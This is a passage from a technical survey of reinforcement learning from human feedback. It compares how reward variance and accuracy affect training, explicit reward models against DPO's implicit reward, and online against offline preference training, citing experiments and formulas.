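| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| *Reward variance* | | | *0.000061* | *0.23* |

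The variances differ by a factor of about 3,800, and the lower bounds on training time by the cube root of that, about 16. The effect is easy to see in the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number (a logit) for each response. Without a KL penalty, the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

With the misordered scores, the rates for A, B and C are −0.24, +0.156 and +0.084. With the correctly ordered scores, they are −0.0035, +0.0009 and +0.0026. The expected true reward initially rises about 60 times as fast with the misordered scores, because both B and C are better than A. But the misordered scores would eventually lead the policy to B, while the correctly ordered scores would lead it to C.

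Most of this contrast comes from the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$. If the correct scores are rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1, so that both reward models cover the same range, their variance rises to 0.15. The true reward then initially rises only 1.2 times as fast with the misordered scores as with the correct ones. A fair comparison must therefore put reward models on a common scale, as Razin's team did in their experiments.

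Normalization can't fix every case. Suppose there is a fourth response, D, that the policy almost never gives and that the accurate reward model scores at 1. The model's scores already run from 0 to 1, so normalizing them leaves the three likely responses between 0 and 0.02. The proofs use this kind of construction to show that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with a very inaccurate one.

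Training software corrects part of the scale problem. Gao and colleagues expected that rescaling the rewards would hardly affect their runs, since their optimizer, Adam, adjusts its step size to the size of the gradients. Ivison and colleagues rescaled the advantages in every batch instead of normalizing the rewards, and found PPO robust to differences in reward range. Neither correction changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Dividing all rewards by ten has the same effect on that balance as making $\beta$ ten times larger, so a reward model with compressed scores also keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

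To test the theory, Razin's team trained the 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a policy gradient method that needs less computation than PPO. A separate public reward model provided the true reward. Five of the reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth ranked responses in the same order as the true reward but with smaller differences between their scores.

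| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass over the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on other responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. True reward rose clearly more slowly with the perfectly accurate model, whose rewards were compressed, than with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward even increased true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With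 longer training, the learned rewards stopped producing gains sooner than the true reward did.

The negative correlations shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because the compressed model was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. The other five models rank in the same order on variance as on accuracy on the policy's responses, so they can't show which of the two mattered. The compressed model separates the two and shows that accuracy isn't enough, but it doesn't show how often ordinary reward models combine high accuracy with low variance.

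A further, more realistic experiment used four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score. But it was inaccurate, with a RewardBench score of 65.4, and the increase did not carry over to the true reward. The best reward model differed from one policy to another. Low variance could also explain why the Llama-based reward models failed in PPO, since best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores and would not be affected by it. The benchmark and PPO scores alone can't confirm this.

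### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Shang and colleagues, four of whom co-wrote the reward variance paper, show that some mistakes make no difference to training and some even help. If the reward model gives a wrong score to a response that the policy almost never writes, training hardly changes. A wrong score below the policy's current average usually has little effect either, because training makes such responses less likely anyway.

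Errors in a reward model can help when they underrate mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.44. By the rule for logits above, the mediocre response's logit grows at a rate of 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372, while the best one's grows at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The policy settles on the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, it is less accurate, but training is faster because only the best response gains.

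Shang's team then redefined accuracy so that a wrong ranking doesn't count against a reward model when the rejected responses score below the policy's average. The revised measure usually predicted training results better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4. Their theory covers a simplified policy and a single prompt, and evidently leaves out much of what determines results in real models.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made an earlier and more sweeping claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They used PPO to train small T5 language models to answer factual questions, with reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness saved at different stages of training. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. They suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting.

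The evidence for a paradox is weaker than the title suggests. The "highly accurate" reward models were only 69% to 77% accurate, and the models that graded the results were hardly better, at 70% to 78%. Each task also had only one most accurate reward model and many less accurate ones, so the top result would usually come from a less accurate one even if accuracy made no difference. Chen and colleagues found that for relevance and completeness, the reward models that led to the best results gave more variable scores than the most accurate ones, which fits the theory of reward variance, but for factuality their scores varied less.

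### Diminishing returns, and cases where a better reward model helped

Even with an ideal optimizer, a better reward model might not add much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much true reward a given number of comparisons can buy. They treat the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain over the initial policy satisfies

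$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows only like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. If the KL budget is the smaller of the two terms, extra data doesn't raise the limit at all.

Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The gains closely followed the square root of $\log M$, with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%. They optimized with best-of-N and by directly reweighting the policy's probabilities, so slow policy gradients can't have caused the diminishing returns.

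The mixture in Ivison's study had 4.3 times as many pairs as UltraFeedback, which raises the square root of $\log M$ by only 6%. PPO with the original reward model had gained 5.4 points over the SFT model, and 6% of that is 0.3 points, less than the likely difference between two runs. This is a rough idea of scale, not a prediction, because benchmark points aren't units of reward and the mixture also brought in lower-quality data. But it makes the lack of a visible gain from more pairs less surprising.

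Better reward models help most when they replace poor ones. In the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, as the reward model's RewardBench 2 score rose from 6 to 22 to 42 to 50, the policy's score rose from 38.0 to 54.2 to 56.4 to 60.2. Further improvement in the reward model added almost nothing. The gain also depends on the policy. When Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, the larger policy started out better and gained less.

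A large reward model can still help a newer policy. In the Llama 3 experiments by Ivison and colleagues, replacing an 8B reward model with a 70B one raised the overall score by 0.9 points. Reasoning improved by 3.8 points and truthfulness by 3.2, while the other four categories changed by at most one point. Reasoning also improved most with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model on Llama 2, and the largest math gains came from combining a 70B reward model with math prompts. Because math answers are right or wrong, a stronger reward model may have more errors to correct there than in general conversation, where a smaller one already captures most of what the benchmarks measure.

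## Do explicit reward models generalize better than DPO's implicit reward?

PPO relies on its reward model to score responses that nobody has labelled. DPO also depends on generalization, because its loss covers only labelled pairs, but the policy writes new responses for users. When researchers train both kinds of reward on the same pairs, the explicit reward model usually ranks unfamiliar responses more accurately, by about three percentage points with large training sets. Math and code are a partial exception, and more accurate ranking doesn't necessarily produce a better policy.

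### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit rewards using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Each run used preference pairs from UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena. They then measured reward accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets, which included summaries of Reddit posts and answers written with the help of a web browser. The table averages the results over the three training sets.

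| Model | Same dataset: explicit | Same dataset: implicit | Other datasets: explicit | Other datasets: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.5% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 77.8% | 78.8% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% | 64.1% |
| Mean | 76.6% | 76.7% | 66.3% | 63.5% |

The two performed equally well on familiar data, where the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons, but the explicit model won more than 90% on unfamiliar datasets. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward's accuracy on those datasets was lower by 3% on average and 7% at most. Most of the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar data was not due to the form of the reward, since even the explicit models lost about ten points. However, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the implicit reward's advantage over guessing was only about five sixths as large as the explicit models'.

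The pattern has exceptions in the detailed results for Gemma 2B, where the implicit reward was ahead in 4 of the 15 pairings of a training set with an unfamiliar test set. After training on Chatbot Arena, for example, it led by about a point on both UltraFeedback and Nectar. The explicit model's largest leads were about five points, including one on Nectar after training on HH-RLHF.

These datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin's team also tested each change separately, using Gemma 2B. The explicit model was more accurate in both tests. To change the prompts, they trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, both labelled by the same group of annotators. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, one of them already tuned with several rounds of DPO.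 GPT-4 labelled the new pairs by UltraFeedback's procedure.

### How one training step affects other responses

Accuracy figures don't reveal why the two rewards differ. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause by working out what a single training step does to responses outside the training pair. (Noam Razin also led the work on reward variance, and Yong Lin is the first author of the 2024 comparison.)

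A language model encodes the text it has processed so far as a list of numbers called the hidden representation. An explicit reward model multiplies the representation of the prompt and the whole response, $h_{x,y}$, by a trainable vector. The implicit reward instead adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens. To compute these, the model multiplies the representation of each partial response by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary.

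Razin and colleagues simplify the problem by keeping the hidden representations fixed and training only the last layer. After one gradient step of size $\eta$ on a pair with prompt $x$, the explicit reward of some other response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ changes by

$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(x',y') = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{x',y'},\; h_{x,y_c}-h_{x,y_r}\big\rangle$$

where $g=\sigma\big(r(x,y_r)-r(x,y_c)\big)$ is a positive weight that shrinks as the reward fits the pair. The angle brackets are an inner product, which is large when two representations point the same way. The score of $y'$ therefore rises if its representation is closer to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. The words in the response matter only through the representation.

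For the implicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}(x',y') \approx \eta\, g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}(y_c)\,\big\langle h_{x',y'_{<k}},\,h_{x,y_{c,<l}}\big\rangle-\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}(y_r)\,\big\langle h_{x',y'_{<k}},\,h_{x,y_{r,<l}}\big\rangle\Big]$$

The sums compare every token of $y'$ with every token of the training response. The inner products are still there, but each now has a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. For a training response $v$, it is

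$$\rho_{kl}(v)=\mathbf{1}[y'_k=v_l]-\pi(y'_k\mid x,v_{<l})-\pi(v_l\mid x',y'_{<k})+\sum_{t}\pi(t\mid x',y'_{<k})\,\pi(t\mid x,v_{<l})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is always positive for identical tokens but can be negative for different ones, especially if each would have been a likely choice in the other's place. Synonyms often meet this condition, so raising the reward of one answer can lower the reward of another with the same meaning.

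Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement and has four possible one-word answers. The training pair has "yes" as the preferred answer and "no" as the rejected one. All the values below are invented. Changes in implicit reward are in units of $\eta g\beta^2$ (with a prompt representation of length 1) and changes in explicit reward are in units of $\eta g$, so values can be compared only within a column.

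| Answer | Initial probability | Hidden representation | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | 0.5 | (1, 0.2) | +0.6 | +2.0 |
| Sure | 0.3 | (0.9, −0.3) | −0.4 | +1.8 |
| No (rejected) | 0.1 | (−1, 0.2) | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| Never | 0.1 | (−0.8, 0.4) | −0.4 | −1.6 |

For "sure", the coefficient is −0.3 − 0.5 + 0.36 = −0.44 against the chosen answer and −0.3 − 0.1 + 0.36 = −0.04 against the rejected one, a difference of −0.40. The result for "never" is the same. Probabilities must sum to 1, so when "yes" gains more than "no" loses, the other two answers both become less likely. The implicit reward therefore doesn't learn which of the two expresses agreement, but the explicit reward does, because the representation of "sure" resembles that of "yes".

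### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin's team turn this example into a theorem with three assumptions. The hidden representations are fixed, every training response is a single token, and both kinds of reward are able to rank the training pairs perfectly. The test responses are single tokens that never occurred as responses in training. With a small enough step size, the accuracy of the implicit reward on such a test set is exactly 50% throughout training. The explicit reward model eventually ranks correctly at least those test pairs that the vector

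$$u^*=\arg\min_{u}\|u\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big\langle u,\;h_{x,y_c}-h_{x,y_r}\big\rangle\ge 1\ \text{ for every training pair}$$

ranks correctly. This vector separates the chosen from the rejected representations by the widest possible margin. If the representations reflect meaning well, it will rank many unseen answers correctly too.

A step on "yes" and "no" changes only those two tokens' rows of the unembedding matrix. The rows for "sure" and "never" don't change, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model and their implicit rewards are tied. The accuracy is 50% because a tie counts as half a correct answer.

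In practice, training also changes the hidden representations, and long responses share most of their tokens with responses in the training set. The theorem therefore isolates a mechanism without measuring how strong it is in real models. It also concerns only new responses. Razin and colleagues note that, under similar conditions, Im and Li proved that implicit rewards can generalize well to unseen prompts when the possible responses stay the same.

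### Paraphrased answers

The first experiment used a task almost as simple but trained whole networks. The prompts asked four small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, whether they agreed with various statements. The four chosen responses were short expressions of agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the four rejected ones expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". After training on 80 prompts, both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly on both old and new prompts.

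Razin's team then replaced the responses with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement. The explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked about 2% of pairs correctly.

An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so training must have pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. One reason may be that the paraphrases expressing agreement begin with "My". Two of the four rejected responses in the training data also begin that way, but none of the chosen ones do, so a reward that depends on tokens would penalize that opening. This fits the proposed mechanism, but it also means that the 2% figure may be specific to these few sentences. With other paraphrases, the implicit reward might do better or be uninformative.

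### Six models on seven test sets

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with three runs of each. GPT-4.1 rewrote the test responses using as little of the original wording as possible, and translated them into French and Spanish. These three sets test a token-level shift, in which the words change but the meaning stays the same. Math and code problems test a domain shift. Each test set had 200 pairs.

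| Test set | Type of shift | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | None | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | Token-level | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | Token-level | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | Token-level | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench math | Domain | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | Domain | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | Domain | 75.4% | 83.0% |

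The explicit models did better than the implicit rewards on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs in all 18 runs. They were also more accurate under token-level shift, averaging 66.5% against 60.2%, but less accurate under domain shift, at 62.1% against 72.0%.

Razin et al. conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to token-level shifts than explicit reward models. Implicit rewards were less accurate on reworded responses, but the gap barely changed with paraphrasing, from 10.6 points on the original responses to 10.8, and it shrank to 2.9 and 5.0 points on the translations. Razin et al. also attribute the gap on the original responses to token-level shifts, since new responses from the same dataset use different words from those in training.

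The paraphrases support that account better than the translations do. Paraphrasing removed about a quarter of the explicit models' accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing, and almost half of the implicit rewards'. Translation removed about 40% for the explicit models but only about 20% for the implicit rewards. A reward that relied entirely on English wording should have fallen close to 50% in French. Translations preserve length, layout and numbers, and the implicit rewards may have depended on those as well.

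Training on math gave much clearer evidence of sensitivity to wording. After training on 1,000 RewardMATH pairs, both kinds of reward ranked about 97% of new RewardMATH pairs correctly. On RewardBench's math problems, which cover the same subject in a different style, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards 51.5%. The implicit rewards trained on math did worse on those problems than the ones trained on general chat, which scored 73.7%.

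### Is the reversal under domain shift real?

The implicit rewards' ten-point lead under domain shift comes from two of the three test sets. On RewardBench math, they led by 22.4 points and won 14 of the 18 comparisons. On RewardBench code, they led by 7.6 points, with 13 wins and 5 ties. The two kinds of reward were level on RewardMATH. When the training data was math instead of chat, the implicit rewards again led on code, by 74.0% to 60.4%. On the UltraFeedback test sets, both scored below 50%, which is worse than random guessing, so those results don't show which kind generalizes better to chat.

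Razin and colleagues did not expect the explicit models to do better under domain shift, but their theory doesn't predict the implicit rewards' lead either, and they do not settle what causes it.

Lin and colleagues' Gemma 2B results on the same benchmark sometimes show the opposite. RewardBench's reasoning category consists of math and code problems. The last row of the table averages the math and code results of the six models above it.

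| Study | Training data | Explicit, reasoning | Implicit, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | HH-RLHF | 70.3% | 65.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 83.0% | 71.7% |
| Razin and colleagues | 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs | 63.4% | 78.4% |

With UltraFeedback as training data, the explicit reward model led by 11 points in one study and trailed by 15 in the other. The amount of data may explain the difference. Razin's team used a small sample and trained for five passes, until both rewards ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. Lin's team trained explicit models for one pass over a far larger set. The implicit reward led in only one other case, Chatbot Arena, which was the smallest of Lin's three training sets, with 22,000 pairs.

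An implicit reward might need less data here because it uses probabilities that the language model already computes for math and code, while an explicit model has to train a new output layer. The gap on familiar data may also depend on training size. It was 10.6 points with 2,000 pairs, but averaged less than 2 points across Lin's three models on UltraFeedback. However, the two studies used different base models and test samples, and neither varied the amount of training data on its own. Theory doesn't settle the question, because DPO needed more data in the sparse task that Shi and colleagues constructed.

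A developer with a large general preference dataset can therefore expect an explicit reward model to be somewhat more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, probably including on reasoning. With a few thousand pairs, the better choice may depend on the task.

### Does an implicit reward have to learn to generate?

Another explanation for the gap is that DPO uses one network both to judge responses and to write them. An explicit reward model only has to recognize a good response. A DPO model raises a response's implicit reward by making that response more likely, so it might seem that the model can only learn to judge good answers by learning to write them. In many tasks writing is much harder than judging, and the implicit reward would then be at a disadvantage.

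Razin's team prove that this reasoning is wrong as an account of accuracy. Call a reward a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct response at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. An implicit reward can meet this standard even if the policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)\;\le\; e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

for every prompt. With $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, the probability of answering correctly has to rise by a factor of at most $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model answers correctly once in a trillion attempts, the new policy will do so about once in seven billion. It ranks every pair correctly and is still useless at producing answers. The implicit reward measures a change relative to the reference model, so it can be accurate while the probabilities themselves remain tiny.

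An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles shows the same thing in a trained network. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its starting point. Checking whether a route is valid is easy, but no one knows an efficient way to find a valid one in general. Razin's team trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, on 1,000 ten-vertex graphs, each with one valid and one invalid route, and tested the rewards on 200 more.

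The explicit reward model ranked 98.0% of the test pairs correctly and the implicit reward 99.3%. But the DPO-trained model didn't produce a valid route for any graph, even those from its training data. Results were similar for graphs of eight and twelve vertices.

Two further experiments with Llama 3.1 8B tested other differences between explicit and implicit rewards. An implicit reward also depends on the representations of partial responses, which might be misleading. The researchers therefore built an explicit model that averaged these representations over all partial responses, and it behaved much like the ordinary explicit model. Removing the reference model's probability from the implicit reward didn't close the gap in generalization either.

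Reading a reward from a token's probability is not necessarily a problem. Some reward models ask a language model whether a response is good and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. Razin and colleagues trained such models on the same UltraFeedback pairs and got accuracies of 71.4% on the original test set, 66.6% under token-level shift and 61.6% under domain shift. These accuracies are close to those of the ordinary explicit models and unlike those of the implicit rewards. The response is part of the input in these models, and its own tokens don't compete for probability.

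The Hamiltonian cycle result concerns only accuracy. The difficulty of generating good answers may still help explain why DPO policies perform worse. Razin et al. explicitly do not rule out this separate hypothesis.

### What ranking accuracy says about the policy

A lemma in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states that any policy maximizes the KL-penalized objective for its own implicit DPO reward, as long as the reference model gives some probability to everything the policy can write. This follows directly from the formula for the optimal policy in DPO's derivation.

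A DPO model is already the best policy for its implicit reward, and any error in that reward is an error in the policy. A PPO policy can fall short of the best policy for its reward model, and then it does not benefit from all of the reward model's accuracy.

DPO policies don't necessarily improve as their reward accuracy rises. Reward accuracy doesn't measure how likely the policy is to generate either response in a pair, or how it distributes the rest of its probability. The Hamiltonian cycle model is the extreme case, with 99.3% reward accuracy but no correct answers.

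A milder version occurs in ordinary preference tuning. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo et al., 2026) trained a policy with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked it as it moved away from the reference model. Reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the policy's win rate against the reference model rose, peaked and then fell. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward accuracy would therefore have missed the one with the highest win rate.

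He and colleagues ran the same test with an explicit reward model and GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using a value model. The reward and the win rate rose together throughout training. But at small distances from the reference model, before DPO's decline, DPO had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence. Any weakness in the implicit reward therefore didn't put DPO at a disadvantage early in this experiment.

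Measuring how much the form of the reward matters for the policy requires using both kinds in the same training procedure. Lin's team did this with iterative DPO, in which the policy generates eight responses to each prompt and DPO trains on the two that the reward ranked highest and lowest. They trained both rewards on UltraFeedback and used a different set of prompts for two further rounds with Gemma 2B. The scores are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

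| Reward used to pick the pairs | Before DPO | After DPO on UltraFeedback | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The two extra rounds added 3.8 points with the explicit model and 1.0 with the implicit reward. Both rewards had learned from the same human-free labels, so the explicit model's advantage didn't come from extra preference data. It didn't come from higher reward variance either, because the procedure uses only the order of the scores. (Razin's team did find that explicit models separate responses more widely, which could be a further benefit in PPO.)

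The implicit reward may have helped so little because it came from the policy itself. It scores a response highly if the first round of DPO made that response more likely, so further training on those scores mostly repeats the earlier changes. The explicit model learned from the same pairs but made different errors, so it could correct some of the policy's errors. The experiment used one small model and one benchmark in 2024, but it is more direct evidence about policies than any of the accuracy tests.

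### Newer comparisons and repairs

Work from 2026 supports the same conclusion about accuracy, but with less controlled comparisons. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,097 tasks, each with four responses that differ in style, such as in formality or technical detail. Each prompt describes a situation that only one of the four styles suits. For example, a legal definition of armed robbery has to be precise and formal, while an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop can be casual and long.

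Zhou and Li tested the explicit reward model and the DPO model from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 family. The explicit model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, and the DPO model's implicit reward ranked 55.4% correctly. In picking the right response out of four, where guessing gives 25%, they scored 39.3% and 31.1%. The two finished models share a base model, but Zhou and Li did not retrain them on identical data, so the form of the reward may not be the only cause of the difference.

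The explicit model also led by 5.2 points on math and code prompts, but this doesn't contradict the reversal that Razin's team found. Zhou and Li kept only correct answers to those problems, so their pairs test whether a reward can match a style to a request. Their benchmark doesn't test whether implicit rewards are better at telling right from wrong solutions with little training data.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to repair the implicit reward in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. They attribute the problem to ordinary training rather than to the log-ratio itself, because training constrains only the log-ratio's total over a complete response, not how much each token contributes. If a correct ten-step solution should receive a total of +1, each step could receive +0.1, or a stock phrase near the end could receive the full +1. Both allocations fit the training data equally well, but only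 the first would help to locate a mistake.

Their remedy is to train on every partial response. With $t$ tokens written so far, the score is the average log-ratio per token:

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Training pushes this score above a positive margin if the solution ends in a correct answer and below the negative of that margin if it doesn't. A correct early step sometimes gets a low target because of a later mistake, but over many solutions the score comes to reflect how likely a partial solution is to reach a correct answer.

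On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this method raised the F1 score for finding faulty reasoning steps to 39.1, from 27.8 with a DPO-trained reward. Accuracy at picking the best of several complete solutions rose less, from 25.1% to 28.1%. When the same group used the rewards in GRPO, the policy's average score over eight attempts was 16.3 with the new reward and 14.0 with the DPO-trained one. The method needs final answers that a program can check, so developers can't apply it directly to ordinary preference pairs.

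## Does sampling from the current model explain the gap?

PPO trains on responses that the policy has just generated, while DPO trains on a fixed set that often comes from other models. This difference alone might explain PPO's small lead. If it does, PPO's update rule contributes little to the lead, and DPO should perform about as well as PPO once it also trains on fresh responses.

Researchers can test this because the DPO loss accepts pairs from any source. In online DPO, the current policy generates several responses to a prompt, a reward model or other scorer is used to select a better and a worse one, and the policy takes a DPO step on that pair. The updated policy then generates the next responses. Semi-online DPO uses a slightly outdated copy of the policy to generate responses and replaces the copy every few steps. Iterative DPO replaces it only after a full pass over the prompts.

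### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained policies on fixed and on fresh responses with the same loss. They used IPO, a relative of DPO. If $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses (the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's), the IPO loss for a pair is

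$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \left(s_c - s_r - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference between the two log-ratios grows, while IPO's is lowest when the difference equals $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 for $\beta = 0.1$. (Their main text gives the target as $\beta/2$, but the formula in their appendix leads to $1/(2\beta)$.) They left PPO out because they saw no clear way to run it on a fixed dataset.

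An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model relabelled the pairs in four public datasets in place of people. The offline policies trained directly on these pairs. The online policies trained on their own responses, ranked by a proxy preference model that was trained on the same pairs. The proxy model and the policies each had 770 million parameters. The golden model then compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed baseline.

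The online policies generally won more often than the offline ones at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Tuning can't explain this lead, because the online runs used the same settings throughout, while the offline results include the best of several learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths.

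### Five possible explanations

An online policy changes as it trains, so it sees a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test whether this wider coverage explains the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, since both start from the same model and process the same data. But a new policy trained on the same pairs in shuffled order did little better than one trained on the original offline data. Chatbot Arena was the only clear exception. Light shuffling did no harm, so responses can be slightly out of date and still be just as useful.

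The same proxy preference model labelled the pairs for both runs, so it can't explain this result. Shuffling destroys the match between the responses and the policy that learns from them. Early in training, the policy learns from many responses it would hardly ever write, and later it learns from mistakes it has already stopped making.

The gap does not seem to come from low-quality responses or labels in the offline data. Tang's team had the final online policies write both responses in each pair and the golden model label them. Policies trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model, even though the responses were much better. In case the two responses were too similar, the team also paired responses from step 800 of online training with responses from step 4,000, but this didn't help. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, and so did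 the original dataset, whose responses the SFT model had learned to imitate.

For these small models, closeness to the starting policy therefore mattered more than quality or contrast. This can't be a general rule, because Geng and colleagues improved an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model with pairs written by small Qwen models.

A policy's own ranking skill doesn't explain the quality of its responses. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate. The online policies ranked fewer than half of the dataset's pairs correctly but still produced better responses. Neither kind of policy could rank its own responses better than chance. The proxy preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while the offline policies peaked at about 70% when used as classifiers. The proxy models' higher accuracy may still have helped the online policies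 by giving them better labels.

Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with fine-tuning on the better of two responses, which doesn't train the policy against the worse one. Online training still outperformed offline training except on Chatbot Arena, so the gap isn't limited to contrastive losses. Unlike with IPO, however, training on the shuffled record worked about as well as online training. Coverage may be enough for a policy that only imitates good responses, but one that also learns from bad responses seems to need examples of the mistakes it currently makes.

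The gap between online and offline training shrank slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters, but it did not disappear. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled record shrank faster on two of the three tasks tested, so the order of the data may matter less for larger models. The policies were T5 models, which were already dated in 2024, so it is unclear whether the trend holds for current models.

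### When do fresh responses help?

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit of sampling from the current model depends on how often the starting model already gives good responses. They trained language models with rewards based only on length, so they always knew the true reward. In one task, the shortest possible responses earned the highest reward, but the starting model rarely produced them. In another, responses of average length for the dataset did.

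The researchers varied how many responses PPO collected before updating on them, from 64 to 256, and kept each update at 64 responses. With larger collections, the later updates used staler responses. Fresher responses led to clearly better results when short responses were best, but made no significant difference when average-length ones were. The benefit grew when the preference data also overlapped little with the reference model's responses.

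These fresh responses added no new information about preferences, because the reward model that scored them was trained on the original pairs. They helped by giving the policy that model's feedback on its current behavior.

Sampling from the current model helps more when good responses are rare at the start. Suppose the starting model gives a good response once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 16 responses then has a 1.6% chance of containing one. If training raises the model's rate of good responses to 1%, a new batch has a 15% chance, and at 10% it has an 81% chance. A batch saved from the starting model still has only a 1.6% chance. When good responses are common from the start, the chance is already high, so new samples can't raise it much.

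Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, turn this idea into a theorem. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting model covers the responses of the best policy, $R$ how far the best policy's parameters can be from the start, and $\varepsilon$ the error that remains after training. Without constants and smaller factors, the number of labelled pairs needed is

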